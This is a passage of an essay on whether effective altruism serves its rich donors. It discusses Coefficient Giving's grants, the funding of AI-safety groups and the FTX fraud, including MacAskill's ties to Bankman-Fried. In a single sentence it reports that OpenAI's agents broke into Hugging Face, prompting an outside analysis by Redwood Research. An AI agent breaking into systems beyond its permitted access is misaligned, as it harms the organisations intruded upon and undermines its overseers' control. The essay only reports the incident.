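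Some of the work he paid for did threaten Meta. In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophe and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so nearly all of the burden would have fallen on the largest companies. People who distrust AI regulation often argue that big companies like rules because rules crush small competitors, which may be true of some rules but doesn't fit this bill.

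In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, of which $212 million came from Good Ventures and the rest from GiveWell. The grant will buy some 90 million malaria nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where about one child in 12 dies before the age of five. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths, at a cost of roughly $4,100 each. Without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for the next round of nets. The children the nets protect can't do anything for Moskovitz in return, so the grant is a clear counterexample if "serving donors" means making them richer.

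Becker could fall back on a subtler claim, that a theory can suit a billionaire without raising the price of his shares if it holds that the world's main problem is a shortage of well-spent money, which most rich people would enjoy hearing. But the theory behind malaria nets is just as flattering as the theory behind AI safety, so flattery can't explain why donors moved from one to the other. There is some evidence for the charge against Anthropic's founders, but little for the charge against the couple who have funded most of the movement.

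### Do charities avoid offending donors?

Funding looks worryingly concentrated in one grantmaker, Coefficient. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient's commitment is about as large as everything GiveWell expects to grant in 2026. Coefficient is also giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for the AI research lab Redwood Research.

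A funder this large can shape a field without threatening anyone. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped paying for work on several subjects, including wild animal welfare and the moral status of digital minds. Researchers who depended on the couple behind Good Ventures lost support because of their subjects, not because they had insulted anyone. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

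This shows that donors decide what gets studied, but not that charities censor themselves. To show that, we would need cases where a charity had something unwelcome to say. Anthropic does face plenty of open hostility. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. When a draft AI bill from Anthropic leaked in October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, because it would have overridden so much state law.

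These counterexamples are weaker than they look. A blogger risks less than a charity whose grant is up for renewal. The Times describes the leaders of the nonprofits Moskovitz funds as often worried that pressure from the stock market will override safety at companies like Anthropic. Moskovitz thinks roughly the same, so criticising Anthropic doesn't offend him. A stronger counterexample would be a large grantee that kept its grant after publicly attacking Moskovitz's own conduct, for example by demanding to know which nonprofit holds his shares.

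The test will get harder as the money from AI arrives. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood, which then relied on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, to help analyse the incident. Alina Maria Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. If Redwood's budget in 2028 came largely from Anthropic employees and it discovered something equally embarrassing about Anthropic, publishing could reduce the value of its donors' shares and so how much they could give. If Redwood published anyway and kept its funding, that would be good evidence against Becker. He would have been right if groups that criticised Anthropic kept losing funding while equally competent critics of OpenAI did not.

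Coefficient Giving has recognized part of this problem. It announced in October that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies for charitable reasons, any resulting equity will go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, so it will keep no financial interest in the companies. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover shares that Coefficient's donors own. The evidence so far shows that these charities depend on wealthy donors, but not that they are afraid to displease them.

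### Reputation

Becker has good grounds for saying that giving earns donors moral standing. In his chapter, he recounts how MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried to Musk, who was then buying Twitter. Bankman-Fried's philanthropy had earned him an introduction that most cryptocurrency traders couldn't get. Pollard's article is a milder example. Its account of a record-breaking stock listing opens with two future founders of Anthropic, then doctoral students sharing a car, discussing which charities do the most good.

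The benefit isn't reliable, and a donor who only wanted admiration would do better to fund a hospital wing. Olson reports that the Trump White House has attacked Anthropic over its links to effective altruism. Taylor Budowich, a former official, found a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog in which Dario Amodei said that an adult's death might be two or three times worse than an infant's, and presented it as one of the company's "insane beliefs". Berger concedes that the effective altruist label now has "a lot of baggage".

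Donors have long endowed hospital wings, and Rockefeller and Carnegie also bought respect with their gifts, which limits how much this charge can prove. The philanthropy expert David Callahan told MIT Technology Review that effective altruism had been a "much-needed counterweight" to the usual giving of the very rich, which he considered very inefficient. If rich people will be admired for giving anyway, it is better that they be admired for gifts that work. Becker can reply that it would be better still if nobody were that rich.

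### Taxing the donors

Coefficient has no programme on taxing great wealth, and its donors would lose a lot from such a tax. Becker's theory predicts this, but Coefficient's method of favouring neglected causes could also explain it. When Smith suggested to Berger that American democracy might be falling apart while philanthropists like Coefficient weren't investing in it, Berger said that Coefficient does spend on the United States, but not more because the cause is "not as neglected" as others. The same reasoning could also apply to taxing the rich, since many groups already campaign for it. Coefficient's record gives Berger's answer some support, because it was the first major funder of the movement to loosen American housing rules, a domestic political cause that hardly anyone was organising around at the time.

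Moskovitz is also one of the country's biggest donors to the Democrats, whose last president proposed a minimum tax on the very wealthy. This weakens the claim that he keeps taxes off the agenda to protect his fortune, although his personal politics are separate from what his foundation studies.

Still, whether a cause is neglected is only one part of the comparison that effective altruists say they make. Suppose a $100 million campaign has a 1 per cent chance of winning a wealth tax that raises $50 billion a year for ten years. The expected revenue is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. If a dollar of government spending in a rich country does a hundredth as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets, the campaign is worth as much as $50 million of nets, and the donor should buy $100 million of nets instead. But if the chance of success is 3 per cent, the campaign is worth $150 million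 of nets and the donor should fund it. The answer therefore isn't obvious in advance, though these numbers are invented and leave out any harm the tax might do to investment and any good it might do to politics.

Wealth taxes are indeed absent from the agenda, but both explanations would account for that. Coefficient could help show which is right by publishing a serious estimate of what a campaign for wealth taxes would achieve, with its assumptions stated so that people who aren't billionaires could challenge them. If the campaign scored well and Coefficient still refused to fund it, that would prove Becker's point. A poor score that held up under outside criticism would count heavily against him.

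## What the FTX collapse shows

Sam Bankman-Fried did effective altruism more harm than any of its other donors. Effective altruists recruited him as a student, financed his first company, worked for it, and later gave away his money, at a time when much of what he was spending belonged to FTX's customers.

### From MIT to prison

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at MIT, and advised him to earn to give. Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried dates the advice to 2012, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism*, while TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* puts the first meeting in 2013. Bankman-Fried had been a utilitarian since childhood, and Lewis writes that the argument "struck Sam as simply right". Bankman-Fried took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary.

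In autumn 2017 he founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits. Luke Ding, a former currency trader and a donor to the movement, invested $6 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. Naia Bouscal, an engineer there, told TIME that almost everyone who joined early did so because they were effective altruists.

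The firm nearly broke up within months. Bouscal said that nobody knew how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried treated the firm's own capital and its trading capital as "all one pool". In April 2018 four executives confronted him with a document alleging that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". When he refused their offer to buy him out, they resigned along with about half of the 30 employees. Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong and rebuilt Alameda with a few allies, including Caroline Ellison, who later ran it. In spring 2019 he started FTX.

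FTX was an exchange, so it was supposed to hold customers' money until they traded or withdrew it. But its software let Alameda's account go below zero, with a credit line that eventually reached $65 billion, so Alameda could take out money that other people had put in. After cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2022, Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back, and it repaid them with FTX customers' deposits. That November a leaked balance sheet alarmed the customers, who tried to withdraw billions of dollars within days. FTX didn't have the money and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

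A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). On appeal, Bankman-Fried complained that Kaplan had not let him show the jury that his investments were sound and would eventually have repaid everyone in full. The appeals court rejected this in June 2026, holding that he had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

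Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon that week, and in September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. He still maintains his innocence and calls the collapse "a run on the bank", according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). But banks openly lend out their deposits, while FTX had told customers their money was safe.

Customers have recovered more than many people expected. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payment to creditors, of about $900 million, starting on 31 July. This brought the total for customers with approved claims to 105 per cent of what FTX owed them, although some claims are still in dispute. That percentage uses prices from the day of the bankruptcy, when a bitcoin cost about $17,000. Someone who had one bitcoin on FTX is entitled to about $18,000, but a bitcoin cost roughly $100,000 when the larger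 payments began in 2025.

Part of the money came from a stake in Anthropic, which Bankman-Fried had bought for about $500 million and the bankruptcy managers sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. It would be worth far more now, so he was right that some of his investments were good. But Kaplan had already said at the sentencing that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a lighter sentence for paying back what he stole.

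### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's businesses launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was an adviser.

Published totals for the Future Fund's grants differ mainly because people took them from its records on different dates. By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. By 1 September the total was over $160 million, the figure TIME and most later accounts use. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds $50 million from "regrantors", outsiders to whom the fund had given budgets to distribute. But the $132 million already included regrants, so the $210 million may count some money twice. All of these figures are for commitments, and when the fund's staff resigned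 the day before the bankruptcy, they warned that many grants would probably never be paid.

About $33 million of the $160 million, or roughly a fifth, went to organisations linked to MacAskill. TIME lists $17.9 million for Longview Philanthropy, where he sat on the advisory board; $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he had co-founded; and $1.2 million for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, whose advisory board he chaired. The money went to the organisations, not to him, but it gave him an obvious reason to think well of the donor.

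Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was all the money the charity had received from FTX in 2022.

### "You vouch for him?"

Becker uses the case in two ways. According to Del Río Rodríguez's summary, one is to point to MacAskill's recommendation of Bankman-Fried to Musk. In March 2022, when Musk was becoming interested in buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him, offering to introduce "my collaborator" Bankman-Fried, who wanted to buy Twitter and make it "better for the world". When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to the long-term future of humanity. The texts became public through the lawsuit over the sale.

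Musk soon received similar messages from Morgan Stanley, but Bankman-Fried backed out after he and Musk spoke by phone, according to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022). On the EA Forum, some people thought that MacAskill had merely put two acquaintances in touch. In a discussion titled *Will MacAskill's role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk*, one commenter called that reading "fairly astonishing", since MacAskill had also said how much Bankman-Fried might invest. The commenter was right, because MacAskill was vouching for Bankman-Fried's character four years after several people had warned him about it.

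Becker also calls MacAskill's ability to forecast even the near future "seriously questionable", in a passage that Carrigan quotes approvingly in *Why didn't Will MacAskill predict Sam Bankman-Fried's malfeasance?*. Becker says that MacAskill had far more information than most people and still did not see what would happen a few months after *What We Owe the Future* came out.

The joke doesn't prove much about MacAskill's judgment, because many people with more access to FTX's accounts, and more of their own money at stake, also missed the fraud. Suppose you think MacAskill is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge, and that good judges would have missed this fraud 70 per cent of the time and poor ones 90 per cent. Learning that he missed it should raise your confidence that he is a poor judge from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent.

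TIME reported that at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, and that Beckstead and Karnofsky heard similar complaints. The complaints were that Bankman-Fried lied, had inappropriate relationships with subordinates and refused to adopt ordinary business controls. One person wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". If a good judge who had heard all this would have missed the fraud 30 per cent of the time, and a poor one 80 per cent, your confidence that MacAskill is a poor judge should rise from 50 to 73 per cent. I made these percentages up, but missing the fraud after being warned is clearly stronger evidence of poor judgement than failing to predict it without warning.

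The people who gave the warnings did not foresee the fraud either. None of them reported a specific crime, and prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, after the walkout. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by a former Alameda employee who quit in early 2018, disputes parts of TIME's account. One of TIME's sources remembered Bankman-Fried threatening to destroy critics, but the employee remembered that he didn't mind attempts to talk recruits out of joining. The employee thought he was a bad chief executive who played video games during meetings, and conceded that Alameda's poor bookkeeping made poor bookkeeping at FTX predictable, though the scale of it came as a shock.

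Judging a friend's honesty is also a different skill from estimating the danger of a pandemic. Even if MacAskill is hopeless at judging honesty, Ord's one-in-six estimate is no less likely to be right. The failure matters more for how longtermists act on their estimates, because they have to decide whom to fund and whom to trust with dangerous technology. It is odd that people who urge the world to prepare for unlikely catastrophes took so few precautions against a fairly likely one. Even a 5 per cent chance that the complaints about Bankman-Fried were right would have been reason enough for MacAskill to stop giving him references.

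### Did the ideas license the fraud?

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with some caveats, and would play again. Cowen objected that anyone who keeps playing is almost sure to end up with nothing.

The same game with money shows why. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet has an expected wealth of 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 times the starting sum, after one bet and 1.02^10, or about 1.22 times, after ten. But the gambler must win all ten bets to have any money left, and the chance of that is 0.51^10, or about 0.12 per cent. The expected value is above the starting sum only because about one gambler in 840 ends up with 1,024 times the original stake. Someone who bet 2 per cent of their wealth each time would have an expected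 gain of only 0.4 per cent after ten bets, but would still have about 82 per cent of their money if they lost them all.

Most people would refuse to bet everything they have, because a second billion dollars would improve their lives much less than the first. An altruist has some reason to be bolder, since twice as many malaria nets save roughly twice as many lives. But extra money does less good once a donor has given the best projects all they can use, and Bankman-Fried was becoming rich enough to reach that point.

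He was also betting with other people's money. Suppose a dollar does a hundred times as much good in an effective charity as in a customer's account, and a trader stakes a customer's deposit on a bet that would double the money. If the bet wins, the trader returns the deposit and gives the winnings to charity. If it loses, the customer gets nothing. On a crude calculation, the theft is worthwhile if the bet has more than a 1 in 101 chance of winning. Comparing charities by how much good they do per dollar is a sensible way to choose between bed nets and cash transfers, but the same reasoning can seem to justify stealing.

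Effective altruists reply that they have always rejected this kind of calculation. In November 2022 MacAskill said that the movement had for years stressed honesty and respect for ordinary moral limits, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' funds, "he betrayed me". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* also quotes those words. *What We Owe the Future* had warned against doing harm for the sake of good consequences. The crude calculation also leaves out the chance of getting caught and the damage to everyone else who relies on trust.

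The reply is correct about what the movement taught, but Bankman-Fried may not have accepted that teaching. Ellison testified at the trial that he considered rules against lying and stealing incompatible with his utilitarianism, and that working with him made her more willing to do both. She had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had an incentive to blame him. Still, her account fits what he told Cowen. According to Lawfare, David Z. Morris's book *Stealing the Future* goes further and treats effective altruism as the illness that caused the fraud.

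MacAskill argued in interviews in 2024 that Bankman-Fried probably hadn't acted on any calculation. He cited Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor who found that white-collar criminals rarely weigh the costs and benefits before they act. That may explain how the borrowing began, but it fits less well with the events of June 2022, when Ellison, by her own testimony, drew up seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet for a lender and Bankman-Fried picked one that hid the borrowing from FTX.

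The 2018 walkout from Alameda is the best evidence against blaming the ideas alone. The people who left over its accounts were mostly effective altruists too, and had come to make money for the same causes, but they drew the opposite conclusion from Bankman-Fried and Ellison about how to behave. The ideas probably made it easier for those two to excuse what they did, but most people who held them knew that customers' deposits were off limits.

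### What the network gave him

The evidence that the movement's network helped Bankman-Fried is much stronger. TIME's sources said that without donors from the movement, Alameda would have needed months to raise close to its first $116 million, and would never have got such good terms. The network also supplied employees who believed in the mission and trusted one another, which may be why some of them joined a firm with such poor controls. Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of the three senior colleagues who pleaded guilty and testified against him, had come from the effective altruism movement.

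It also gave Bankman-Fried a reputation. One FTX advertisement showed his face beside a line about making "the biggest global impact for good". On a podcast in 2022, MacAskill described himself as "remarkably aligned with Sam". That August, MacAskill invited guests to a dinner for *What We Owe the Future*. Bankman-Fried hosted it at a vegan restaurant in New York where the tasting menu cost $438 a head.

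People in the same network also tried to stop Bankman-Fried. By 2018 they had written down most of what was wrong with his management and taken it to the movement's leaders. He left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the centre has not explained why. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. This is the best support in the affair for Becker's suspicion of wealthy donors. The leaders seem to have judged Bankman-Fried more gently than they would have judged a poor man, though nobody has shown that they changed their views to please him.

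### Could it have happened without them?

Effective altruism may have been incidental to the fraud at FTX. Alex Mashinsky, who founded the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, got 12 years in prison for a fraud in which moral philosophy played no part. FTX's investors, celebrity endorsers and regulators in the Bahamas had no particular interest in existential risk, and they missed the fraud too. A commenter on the former employee's post noted that FTX had not hired its auditors to examine its internal controls, and another commenter blamed the insiders first and the regulators second.

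Bankman-Fried gave this view some support days after the bankruptcy, when he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that talk of ethics was partly a "dumb game" people play to be liked. He later said he had meant things like corporate greenwashing. The appeals court found that he had spent customers' money on property, political contributions and investments. Even the full $160 million that the Future Fund committed is only 2 per cent of what customers lost.

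But Bankman-Fried was giving away half his salary at Jane Street long before he was famous, so his altruism was probably not just a disguise. Another founder could have run a similar fraud, but he started with the movement's money and people. Ordinary greed and weak regulation explain a good deal of what happened at FTX after 2019, but not how a 25-year-old got over $100 million to trade with or why a philosopher was recommending him to Elon Musk.

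### Inquiries and reforms

Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate in December 2022, and MacAskill, Beckstead and the charity cited the investigation when they declined to answer TIME's questions. In 2024 Effective Ventures reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. The charity published only a short summary of the investigation. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards, and it began to split up so that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would each have their own trustees.

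The split should make conflicts of interest less common, since one small group no longer oversees so many organisations. But Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American arm over its handling of the crisis, said that the movement's leaders had made serious mistakes that Mintz's work did not address, and called for a broader inquiry. It is harder for the leaders to explain why they went on praising Bankman-Fried after what they had heard in 2018 than to answer whether anyone knew of the fraud.

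The former Alameda employee instead proposed that charities check major donors by default, rather than wait until someone is nearly certain a donor is dishonest. A charity can't audit a private company, and FTX fooled investors who had looked at its books. But a routine check could have included calling the people who resigned from Alameda, several of whom were already trying to get the movement's attention.
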